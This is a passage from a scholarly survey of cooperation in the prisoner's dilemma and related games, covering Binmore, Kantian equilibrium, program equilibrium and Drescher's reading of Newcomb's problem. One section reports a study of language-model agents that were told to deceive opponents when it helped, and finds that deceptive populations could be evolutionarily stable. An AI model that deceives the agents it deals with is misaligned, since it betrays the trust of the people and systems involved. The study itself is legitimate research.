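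Binmore's account of payoffs makes his position harder to attack. In his 2011 book *Rational Decisions*, a payoff only records what a player would choose. Writing 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for joint cooperation means that the player would defect if she knew her partner would cooperate. Someone who would cooperate even then, out of guilt or loyalty, is not a counterexample, because the table gave the wrong payoffs for her.

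This deals with cooperators who have different preferences, but not with the symmetry argument. The payoffs record what a player would do if she knew her partner's move, but in the dilemma she doesn't know it. Concluding that she will still defect requires assuming that his move does not vary with hers, and the symmetry argument's premise is that it does.

### What a player may suppose

Bonanno isolates this assumption in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter in the same volume as Binmore's. He calls a choice rational if it is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs. A player who believes that her partner will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so by this definition she is rational to cooperate. The payoff table lists options and preferences but no beliefs, so a critic can't use it to show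 that she is wrong and has to challenge her beliefs instead.

Game theorists usually require independence, which means that when a player imagines acting differently, she must keep the same beliefs about what the others might do. The philosophers William Harper and Robert Stalnaker treat this requirement as part of what the payoff table means, because players who choose separately can't influence each other. The game theorist Robert Aumann built it into his 1987 definition of rationality without stating it. Oliver Board showed in 2006 that players whose beliefs violate independence can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma while each thinks that defecting would not have given her a higher payoff.

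Bonanno doubts that rationality requires players to treat their choices as independent, because choices can be correlated without influencing each other. Aumann gives the example of three players, two of whom went to the same business school. The third may reasonably expect those two to act alike. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn extends this to a player's beliefs about her own choice. In his "dependency equilibria", both players' choices have a common cause, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Bonanno concludes that a player's belief that her partner will match her may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

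The business-school case supports Spohn less than it seems to, because the third player is predicting other people's choices. A player deciding for herself can grant that she and her partner learned the same things at school, but point out that nothing she does now will change what he learned. Causal decision theorists think this settles the matter, while evidential decision theorists think she should also consider what she could infer about his choice from her own. Game theory alone does not determine which view is right. In *Rationality*, Binmore himself argues that interpreting counterfactuals is not part of defining rationality. If so, independence has to come from the description of the game, as Harper and Stalnaker held, and a player with different beliefs may be wrong about her situation without being irrational.

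Fourny (2017) gives up independence deliberately. His "Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium" is for players who would predict each other correctly whatever they did. One finds it by repeatedly striking out outcomes that give a player less than he could guarantee himself:

1. Either player can guarantee himself 1 by defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which somebody gets 0.
2. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. Among these, cooperating guarantees 3, which rules out mutual defection.

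This procedure selects Hofstadter's answer and also applies to games in which the players' positions differ. Binmore would object to the second step because it assumes that a player who cooperates can no longer be exploited, although her partner can still defect.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer introduced Kantian equilibrium in 2010. Each player still cares about her own payoff, but she asks whether she would gain if everyone changed their action in the same way, whereas a Nash player asks whether she would gain by changing only her own. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) defines the simplest version, for players in identical positions: an action a* is a Kantian equilibrium if no other action would give a player more when everybody chose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a* is cooperation.

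Roemer also wanted to cover people who do different amounts. Suppose two people fish in the same lake for x and y hours, and each hour is worth 12 − x − y to the person fishing. A Nash player chooses the hours that are best for her given the other's hours, so each fishes for 4 hours and gets 16. If they choose the number of hours that is best when both fish the same amount, each fishes for 3 hours and gets 18.

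In Roemer's main version, the test is whether anyone would like everybody to multiply their hours by the same factor. Neither person would if the two fish for 6 hours in total, however they divide the hours. One could fish for 5 hours and get 30 while the other fished for 1 hour and got 6, much less than the 16 she would get if both played Nash. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) likewise points out that the result depends on the status quo, and it builds a general model with Nash equilibrium and simple Kantian optimization as special cases.

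Under a different test, an arrangement fails if anyone would like everybody to add the same number of hours. The person fishing for 1 hour would, so the unequal arrangement fails and only 3 hours each passes. The two people would therefore disagree about which kind of change to treat as "the same". *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) finds this conflict between two people who pay for a public good and have the same tastes but different wealth. Several ways of measuring their contributions seem natural, and the two people's interests in choosing among them can be strictly opposed. Roemer had answered a related criticism in 2020 by insisting that Kantian reasoning presupposes symmetry. That restriction is reasonable, but unequal partners must then settle the terms of cooperation by some other means, as Gauthier did with his theory of bargaining.

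Binmore's reply to his mother also applies to Kantian players. If one person keeps to 3 hours on the lake, the other does best by fishing for 4.5 hours. The one who fishes longer then gets 20.25, and the other gets 13.5. Roemer can accept these figures because he offers his theory as a model of how people with a cooperative ethos behave. It would conflict with Binmore's view only if Roemer also claimed that a person who cares solely about her own payoff must reason as a Kantian.

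### Dispositions that others can see

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) rejects what he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, which he finds in Gauthier's and Frank's books. He says that Darwin had considered and dismissed the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions through their faces, and that any newspaper has plenty of stories of successful deceit. But such stories don't show how often people detect a cheat. In the experiments that Sparks and colleagues reviewed, participants did somewhat better than chance.

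A stronger objection applies even if everyone can read everyone else perfectly. Either a player's disposition is fixed by the time the others read it, or it isn't. If it is fixed, the players' real choice was which disposition to have. With Hofstadter's payoffs, Gauthier's players face this game:

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
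| **Straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In this game, a constrained maximizer never does worse than a straightforward maximizer and sometimes does better, so an orthodox game theorist can recommend constrained maximization. But the game no longer includes the payoffs of 5 and 0, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is not assured either, because if both players are straightforward maximizers, neither gains by being the only one to change disposition.

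MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier applies if a player's disposition is not fixed. She can drop it after her partner has read it, so he cannot predict from her face what she will do.

McClennen would reject the second half of this argument because it assumes separability. The first half is harder to rebut, since a device that fixes a player's choice in advance has the same effect as one of Schelling's commitments.

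### Correlation without a new principle of reason

The philosopher Brian Skyrms looked for a way cooperators could survive whether or not they had good reasons to cooperate. He developed his answer in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) and *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In models of this kind, individuals inherit a strategy instead of choosing one, and those whose strategies earn more leave more descendants.

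If individuals meet at random, defectors always earn more and cooperators die out. Suppose instead that an individual meets one of its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. With Hofstadter's payoffs, their average earnings are:

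- cooperator: 3r + 3(1 − r)x
- defector: 1 + 4(1 − r)x

When r is below 1/3, defectors earn more whatever their share of the population, and they take over. The same is true of cooperators when r is above 1/2. In between, the two types can coexist. At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles at one-third cooperators, and both types earn 1.8.

Cooperation can spread in this way even though defecting strictly dominates it. The formulas weight each payoff by the probability of meeting that type of partner given one's own type, just as EDT weights outcomes by their probability given an act. Skyrms, who had earlier formulated a version of causal decision theory, concluded that Jeffrey's theory is the right framework for evolution with correlated partners. In Skyrms's account, correlation can arise because relatives tend to share a strategy, because individuals that stay near their birthplace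 tend to meet their own kind, or because some individuals can detect or signal who will cooperate. Gauthier's constrained maximizers rely on detection.

If two sisters cooperate because they inherited the same tendency, one who could choose freely would still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting, because her sister would cooperate regardless. Binmore can therefore accept Skyrms's explanation without changing his mind about what is rational. The case is different where partners find each other by detection, because someone who started cheating might lose her cooperative partner.

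*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) connects this kind of evolution with Roemer's theory through Berge equilibrium, in which the players' choices serve one another's payoffs instead of their own. It reports that in symmetric social dilemmas, evolution selects this cooperative behaviour if individuals meet their own type often enough. In symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are generally Kantian equilibria, so evolution could produce people who act as if they had asked Roemer's question.

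### Players who may give themselves away

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, returned to players who are partly transparent to each other. Their players may detect a change of plan while there is still time to respond, whereas Gauthier's detect a general disposition.

Their example is a pair of firms that can sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger penalty p, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each has to discuss its decision with its board, and it believes that a decision to sue would leak to the other firm with probability ε. The other firm would then sue as well. If a firm expects the other to cooperate unless there is a leak, it gets 0 by cooperating and r − pε by suing. It should therefore cooperate when

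pε > r.

If the penalty is ten times the reward, a leak only has to be more than 10% likely to deter defection. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the probability would have to exceed one half, because defecting yields 5 if the plan stays secret and 1 if it leaks, while mutual cooperation yields 3. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because suing causes the leak and the leak causes retaliation. In Hofstadter's case, no player's choice affects another's, so the example does not support superrationality.

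In the general theory, each player has beliefs about what the others would do if he switched strategy. He is rational if, given those beliefs, he expects no switch to leave him better off. Suppose everyone is rational, everyone believes the others would remain rational even if he switched, and so on without end. Suppose also that players believe a switch would leave the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged. Then they choose only strategies that ordinary game theory allows, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

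Without that restriction, the theory rules out a strategy only if its best payoff is worse than another strategy's worst, and then repeats the test on the strategies that remain. In Hofstadter's table, cooperating yields at most 3 and defecting yields at least 1, so cooperation survives. It survives in every prisoner's dilemma, because joint cooperation is always better than joint defection. But defecting can yield 5 and cooperating can yield 0, so defection survives too, and the theory doesn't recommend either one.

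Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, added assumptions that lead to testable predictions. A player who intends to cooperate believes that others will cooperate with probability β, and that each of them would notice a decision to defect with probability α and then defect too. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. The player expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting, so he should cooperate if and only if

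αβb ≥ c.

If b is three times c, the product of the two probabilities must be at least 1/3. If α is 0, the condition always fails, as the dominance argument implies.

Capraro and Halpern compared the model with patterns that earlier experimenters had found in four games:

| Game | What players do | When they cooperate more |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Pay a cost to benefit the other player | The benefit is larger or the cost is smaller |
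| **Traveler's dilemma** | Claim a sum of money, with a bonus for the lower claim and a penalty for the higher | The bonus and penalty are smaller |
| **Public goods game** | Pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally | Each contribution returns more, or there are more players |
| **Bertrand competition** | Set a price, and the cheapest firm gets all the sales | There are fewer firms or the lowest allowed price is lower |

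In the public goods game, more players make cooperation more attractive. Suppose each player has $1, and every dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to everybody. Keeping the dollar saves a player 60 cents, but it may lead others to keep theirs. If α and β are both 1/2, he expects to lose 10 cents for each other player by keeping it, so he should contribute once there are at least seven players. In Bertrand competition, more players make cooperation less attractive, because a single firm that charges less than the others takes all the sales.

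These comparisons support the model's predictions about which games produce more cooperation. They don't show that players believe their plans may leak, since the experiments did not measure α. Most such experiments also use anonymous players at computers, so nobody can see guilt in another player's face. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are "arguably inappropriate".

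Binmore's explanation is similar. He reports that slightly more than half of first-time players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and thinks they are following norms from daily life, where people meet repeatedly and punish cheats. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma in East Africa, her assistants at once called it the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Villagers enforce contributions to a real harambee, but nobody could enforce them in the game.

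Binmore relies most on evidence from people who play repeatedly against new partners. He cites two surveys of public goods experiments in which about 90% of players end up contributing nothing. Capraro and Halpern's list of patterns doesn't include this decline, though their model could account for it if experience lowered α or β. Either way, the decline suggests that many early cooperators had misjudged the game. It is much weaker evidence against cooperating when other players really can detect a player's plans.

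### Whether changing the game solves it

Binmore could also say that firms with leaky boards are playing a longer game, not a prisoner's dilemma, because each can discover the other's plan and respond to it. Halpern and Pass considered writing out that longer game. But each response could also leak and prompt another, without end, and the theorist would have to specify the chance of every leak. It would also be unclear what a firm "intends" if it could revise its plan at any moment. Halpern and Pass therefore kept the original payoff table and represented possible leaks in the players' beliefs.

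For the two firms, the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the game, since either description implies that they should cooperate if pε is greater than r and they expect cooperation from each other. It matters more when someone claims to have solved the original dilemma. Schelling's enforceable promises, Howard's tournament of programs and Gauthier's visible dispositions all give players a reason to cooperate by making one player's choice respond to something about the other. People who design institutions or write programs can often arrange this, so a changed game may be all they need. But it doesn't help a prisoner whose partner can't learn anything about him. That prisoner has a self-interested reason to stay silent only if he may treat his own choice as evidence of his partner's.

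## Program equilibrium, 2004 to 2026

Game theorists who reject superrationality can still accept cooperation between programs that read each other's code, because each program's move depends on the other's code. McAfee and J. V. Howard showed in the 1980s that such programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium" and proved a general theorem about it. Most later work builds on his paper.

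### Tennenholtz's definition

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, such as the proxies that bid for eBay users. He took his main idea from John von Neumann's 1945 design for a computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. His example is two programmers who each decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Each would most like to keep his own space private while the other shares, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

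Each player submits a program, which can read all the submitted programs before it chooses the player's move, possibly at random. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the same rule as Howard's MIRROR. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each player then gets 3, and a player who submits anything else against this program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz's programming language has a built-in command for comparing programs, so his program doesn't have to reconstruct its own text. The language has no loops, so every program finishes.

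Tennenholtz's references include Neyman, Megiddo and Wigderson, and Rubinstein's 1986 article on automata, but not McAfee, Hofstadter, Gauthier or Rubinstein's 1998 book. He mentions "Howard and Danielson" as writers on conditional moves, but lists no work by either and doesn't say whether he means J. V. or Nigel Howard. He refers readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for an overview. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit J. V. Howard's 1988 article with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further.

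### Which payoffs programs can reach

In game theory, a "folk theorem" shows that players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium, usually because they can punish each other over a long series of games. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that play a game only once.

His theorem uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold him if he replies as well as he can to their strategies. For player i it is

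vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own moves of uᵢ),

where uᵢ is his expected payoff and the others may randomize, each independently. In the prisoner's dilemma both threat points are 1. The theorem states that players can get a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of independently chosen strategies produces those payoffs, and every player gets at least his threat point.

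The proof for two players runs as follows:

1. Both players submit the same program. As in Rubinstein's construction, it carries out the agreement if the texts match and punishes the other player if they don't. The punishment is the strategy that holds him to his threat point.
2. A player who submits a different program gets at most his threat point. He gets at least that much under the agreement, so he has no reason to deviate.
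3. No equilibrium can give a player less than his threat point, because he could submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays his safest strategy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this guarantees him the threat point.

With more than two players, the program also specifies each player's part in punishing each of the others. Rubinstein's two-player version used fixed moves, whereas Tennenholtz allowed random moves and any number of players.

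*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a trust game to show how this works when the players' positions differ. A sender has $3, which he can keep or send to a receiver. Sending doubles the money to $6. The receiver can be greedy and return $2, or be charitable and return $4. They choose simultaneously, and the sender's payoff is listed first.

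| | Receiver is greedy | Receiver is charitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender keeps the money** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Sender sends it** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

Without programs, the sender keeps his money, because if he sent it, the receiver would do better to be greedy. The sender gets 3 and the receiver gets 0. These are also the threat points, since the sender can always get 3 by keeping the money, and doing so leaves the receiver with nothing.

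Suppose the sender agrees to send the money and the receiver agrees to be charitable with probability 3/4. On average, he then gets 3.5 and she gets 2.5. To enforce this, both submit a program that sends the money or randomizes as agreed if the two programs' texts match. If they don't match, the sender's copy keeps the money and the receiver's copy plays greedy. A sender who deviates gets at most 3, and a receiver who deviates gets 0.

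The theorem does not determine which agreement they will reach. If the sender always sends the money and the receiver is charitable with probability c, the sender gets 2 + 2c and the receiver gets 4 − 2c. Any c from 1/2 to 1 gives an equilibrium, so the payoffs can range from 3 each to 4 for the sender and 2 for the receiver.

Even the prisoner's dilemma has program equilibria with unequal payoffs. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the first player gets 1.8 and the second gets 3.8. The first can't do better, because any other program would get her at most 1. Players who submit programs therefore need a theory of bargaining, as Gauthier's players did.

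### An ordinary equilibrium of a larger game

Tennenholtz's argument does not require a new view of rationality. Each player holds the other's program fixed when he compares his options, as Binmore demands. The other program's move still varies with his choice, because that program reads the text he submits. A causal decision theorist would therefore submit the matching program if she expected the other player to submit it too.

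The program also serves as the commitment. A player who has submitted it can't change his mind after the other program has read it, so he never faces the later choice of whether to follow through, which caused trouble for Gauthier and McClennen. In effect, each player makes one of Schelling's enforceable promises, on condition that the other makes the same promise. This works only if the program that runs is the one the other program read. It also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two programs that always defect are an equilibrium as well.

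### Lotteries, computing time and contracts

Tennenholtz's programs can randomize only independently, which limits what they can achieve in some games. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two players who can each fight or relinquish. If only one fights, he gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. If each fights with probability f, each expects

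2f² + 10f(1 − f) = 10f − 8f²,

which is at most 3.125, at f = 5/8. They would get 5 each on average if a single coin toss decided who fights.

To reach such payoffs without an outside coin, Kalai and colleagues let players randomize over what they submit. Each submits a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the descriptions match, the mechanism adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. One player fights if the result is below 1/2, and the other fights if it isn't. As long as one player picks a number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery. If the descriptions differ, both play their fallback moves. Here the fallback is to fight, so a player who proposes another lottery gets at most 2.

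They proved that in any finite two-player game, players with suitable "commitment devices" can reach any pair of payoffs that a joint lottery can produce, provided each player gets at least his threat point. The devices are voluntary, because each player may instead play the original game without revealing his move. For example, suppose divorcing spouses face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other option and sometimes better. But much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, the flexible lawyer also takes advantage of a spouse who has no lawyer and simply cooperates.

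A device responds to the other player's device rather than to their eventual move. This matters because promises about moves can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises.

Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, removed the ban on loops. Players may submit any program, but each player's payoff is multiplied by a constant δ, slightly below 1, for every step their own program takes, and a player whose program never finishes gets nothing. The agreed program first checks whether the opponent's text is the expected one. If it isn't, the agreed program runs the opponent's program to find out its move, then makes the reply that hurts the opponent most.

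This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. If punishing a player requires guessing which of two moves he will make, Tennenholtz's program must randomize and is right half the time, while Fortnow's is always right. Fortnow's players can therefore enforce some agreements that Tennenholtz's can't. They can also reach an agreement in a game that has no Nash equilibrium. In this game, each player names a whole number, and the higher number wins $100, or both players get $50 if they tie. The agreed program names 1 if the opponent is also using the agreed program. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and names a number one higher. Two players who keep to the agreement get almost $50 each, and a player who deviates gets nothing.

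The economists Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, approached the subject from contract law. Pennsylvania exempts people who live in another state from its income tax if that state has a reciprocal agreement. But if a reciprocal law is one that exempts residents of states with reciprocal laws, the definition refers to itself. Peters and Szentes gave such contracts a precise meaning by assigning every text a Gödel number and letting a contract depend on the number of the other player's contract:

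1. Start with a template containing a blank, x: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is that of the text you get by decoding x and writing x in its blank. Otherwise defect."
2. The template has a number of its own, g. Write g in the blank.
3. Decoding g gives the template, and writing g in its blank gives the contract just made. The contract therefore cooperates only with an identical contract.

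Howard's program used its stored text twice to solve the same problem. The published version, Peters and Szentes (2012), contains a folk theorem for players who know all the facts about the game. When players have private information, such contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could arrange.

### One changed character

Tennenholtz's program is as fragile as MIRROR, which an extra space could defeat. Oesterheld points out that if one player submits Tennenholtz's program and the other words the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", both programs defect. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is much harder for people who write long programs separately, perhaps years apart.

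A program that tests its opponent's text more loosely can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues proposed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. This works between programs that are written differently, but Cooper and colleagues note that such a proof may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network.

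### Simulating the opponent

A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would get stuck in the endless loop that Howard avoided. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small change:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

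When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1 − ε. The chance of at least k simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which falls towards zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 1/100, that is 99, and the chance of more than 1,000 is about one in 23,000. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, even if one program's source code has extra spaces.

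We can check that the opponent cannot gain by deviating. Suppose the opponent submits a program that finishes and cooperates with probability p against Oesterheld's program. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 4q − p(1 + q) with Hofstadter's payoffs. For any ε below 1/3, this rises with p, reaching 3 at p = 1. A program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε.

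As ε approaches zero, the formula becomes 1 + 3p − p², which Hofstadter obtained by assuming that two players cooperate with the same probability. Game theorists objected that a player is not justified in assuming this. Here the assumption is almost exactly true, because one program simulates the other and copies its action.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. He also shows how to convert other strategies that respond only to the last move into programs for one-shot games.

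Like Gauthier's conditional cooperator, the program cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, even though it could easily gain by defecting against them. Filan finds this a pity. Oesterheld replies that a program that appears to cooperate unconditionally may be a test. Its author may have chosen at random between submitting it and submitting a second program, which cooperates only with players who cooperate with the first. A player that would defect against the first program would then face defection whenever the author had submitted the second.

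The claim that simulation is more robust remains partly informal. Oesterheld says that researchers have good examples of harmless changes that should not end cooperation, but no accepted definition of equilibrium that captures them all. For example, they have not agreed on how severely to punish a program that defects 5% of the time.

### More than two players

Oesterheld's program works poorly with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. That is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the process may never end. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have broken the agreement or may be punishing player 3 for breaking it, so player 1 can't tell whom to punish.

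Cooper and colleagues solved this by having the programs simulate a repeated game. Each program reads a shared sequence of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and the number of values it has read determines which imaginary round it is in. In the first round, it plays its opening move. In any later round, it simulates all the programs in every earlier round before it moves. It does this by giving them the sequence with some of the initial numbers removed, and the results let it identify which program defected first. The process ends because simulations only go back to earlier rounds. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so each program has to store its results to keep the average running time finite.

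With a shared random sequence, such programs can reach any payoffs that a joint lottery could produce and that give every player more than his threat point. Without one, they sometimes can't. In Cooper and colleagues' example, three pirates with 30 gold pieces get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Any two pirates can enforce a split of 9 each by both hiring lawyers, but a single lawyer has no effect on a defector.

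The first pirate can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. Each opponent therefore has a 1/4 chance of seeing no defection at all, in which case it has to cooperate. If it sees one, it hires a lawyer. The draws are independent, so both hire lawyers with probability 9/16, and the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 if he really defects and 10 if he doesn't, or 13 on average. His expected payoff is

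9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 he gets by cooperating. Punishing him by defecting would still leave him with about 10.66, and no other response is harsher.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs of the kind they define can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes such programs can reach is an open question. Their new program still improves on Oesterheld's, even with two players. In the trust game, it can sustain an agreement in which the receiver is charitable about half the time. Oesterheld's program can't, because it bases its choice on only one simulated move, which isn't enough to distinguish greed that the agreement allows from cheating.

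### Programs written by language models

For most of this history, people wrote the programs by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying mainly on familiar names. The models had more trouble classifying strategies that used randomness.

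This is good evidence that the models can follow code, but the question doesn't distinguish a conditional cooperator from one that anybody can exploit, because both cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates.

In a second experiment, agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten independent runs had ten stages. At every stage, the agents saw their opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could read the opponent's current code before playing a ten-round game. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others (the cooperative agents) to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. All three kinds generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost some payoff, but not much, to the other two kinds.

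The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many became versions of tit for tat. The agents still adapted to each other, but mainly between stages, in response to what they had already seen. Another language model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. Cooperation in these games could therefore come from ordinary repetition, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would find Tennenholtz's equilibrium in a game played once.

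Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, agents collected coins on a grid, and an agent that took the other player's coin gained 1 point while the other player lost 2. In this game, the plain payoff maximizers displaced both other kinds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the stable populations approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three sets of instructions and doesn't check whether some other program would do better.

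## Drescher's means-end account of Newcomb's problem, 2006 to 2011

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate without a new view of rationality, because one player's choice of program affects what the other program does. The AI researcher Gary Drescher defended the stronger claim that an agent can have good reason to act for the sake of something its act does not affect, such as money already in a box.

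In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) tried to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with consciousness, choice and ethics. He was an independent scholar whose earlier book described a program that learns somewhat as infants do in Jean Piaget's theory of development. He came to Newcomb's problem through the old worry that determinism makes deliberation pointless, since the laws of physics would already settle what we will do.

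### A machine that chooses

In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, Drescher (2009) answered with the example of a simulated world whose program fixes everything that will happen there. An agent has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it moved each way, compares the results and moves right.

Drescher called such an agent a choice machine. The agent was never going to move left, but it still had to consider doing so, because that reasoning was part of what kept it from the cliff. Clark's (2006) review of *Good and Real* quotes the book's comparison with a motor. A motor exerts force even though its turning was predetermined, and Drescher thought that a predetermined choice is likewise still a choice. An agent that stopped deliberating because the future is fixed would get less of what it wants.

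Many philosophers would accept that it makes sense to act for the sake of a future that nobody can alter. Drescher, unusually, applied the same reasoning to the past. In his picture of physics, past and future events are equally fixed, so the fact that nobody can alter the past doesn't show that acting for its sake is futile.

### Means without causes

Drescher's argument runs roughly as follows:

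1. To choose, an agent asks what would be the case if it took each act. An act is a means to a goal if the goal would obtain if the agent acted that way.
2. The link is usually causal. Moving right is a means to having the fruit because it brings the agent to the fruit.
3. What the agent needs to know, however, is only what would be the case if it acted. Some links of this kind hold without causation.
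4. An agent that ignored those links would give up goals it could have achieved.

Drescher called the link a subjunctive means-end relation, and illustrated the third step with an example about raising his right hand. In the example, physics is deterministic, and a past state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics imply that his right hand is raised a billion years after that state. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand now. Doing so changes nothing in the past, but the past state had P if and only if he raises it.

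Drescher said that he had a choice about whether the past state had P. In comments on LessWrong, he avoided saying that an agent "controls" such things, because the word suggests causal influence.

A causal decision theorist could reply that saying the ancient universe had P is just a roundabout way of saying that Drescher will raise his hand, so wanting one is hardly different from wanting the other. The example therefore shows that a non-causal link can be perfectly reliable, but not that such a link ever matters to someone with ordinary goals. Newcomb's problem adds an ordinary goal, money, which the predictor pays out according to a property much like P.

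In an earlier, similar proposal, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which his double throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie said that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, and that this is just as good as causing it for getting things done. Drescher criticized Leslie's advice to choose as though one were also choosing for similar agents. Drescher wanted a reason to suppose that those agents would act alike, rather than a theory that simply assumed they would.

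### Telling a means from a correlation

Once a means no longer has to cause its end, too much may count as a means. According to Clark, the book leads up to Newcomb's problem with the example of crossing a street safely. A careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear, so if we suppose that she is crossing now, we can infer that it is clear. But she would be foolish to rely on that inference in deciding to cross. The correlation exists because she looks first, and it would break down if she began crossing in order to make the road clear. The link between Drescher's hand and the ancient universe would not break down in this way, since it holds whatever his reason for raising the hand.

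In August 2009 Drescher gave a more abstract version of the trap. An agent chooses among several numbered acts, and act *i* is worth *i*. It has worked out that act 7 is worth 7, and now considers act 6. It reasons that it always picks the best act, so if it picked act 6, act 6 would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is valid, but the agent also knows that act 6 is worth 6.

The contradiction arises because the agent is supposing something false, namely that it picks act 6. To imagine an act it won't perform, it must set aside some of what it knows. Drescher thought that theories of choice differ in what they set aside:

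| What the agent may reason from when it imagines an act | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics as they apply to the future, and all past and present facts except those about its own decision-making | CDT |
| Not specified | EDT |
| Facts about the future too | Fatalism, on which choice is pointless |

Drescher wanted a rule that kept the link between the chooser and an accurate prediction but dropped the pedestrian's inference. He described the book's theory as something like a modified form of EDT, and told his audience in 2009 that he had no precise account of the relation. He meant his examples to show which answers a successful account would have to give.

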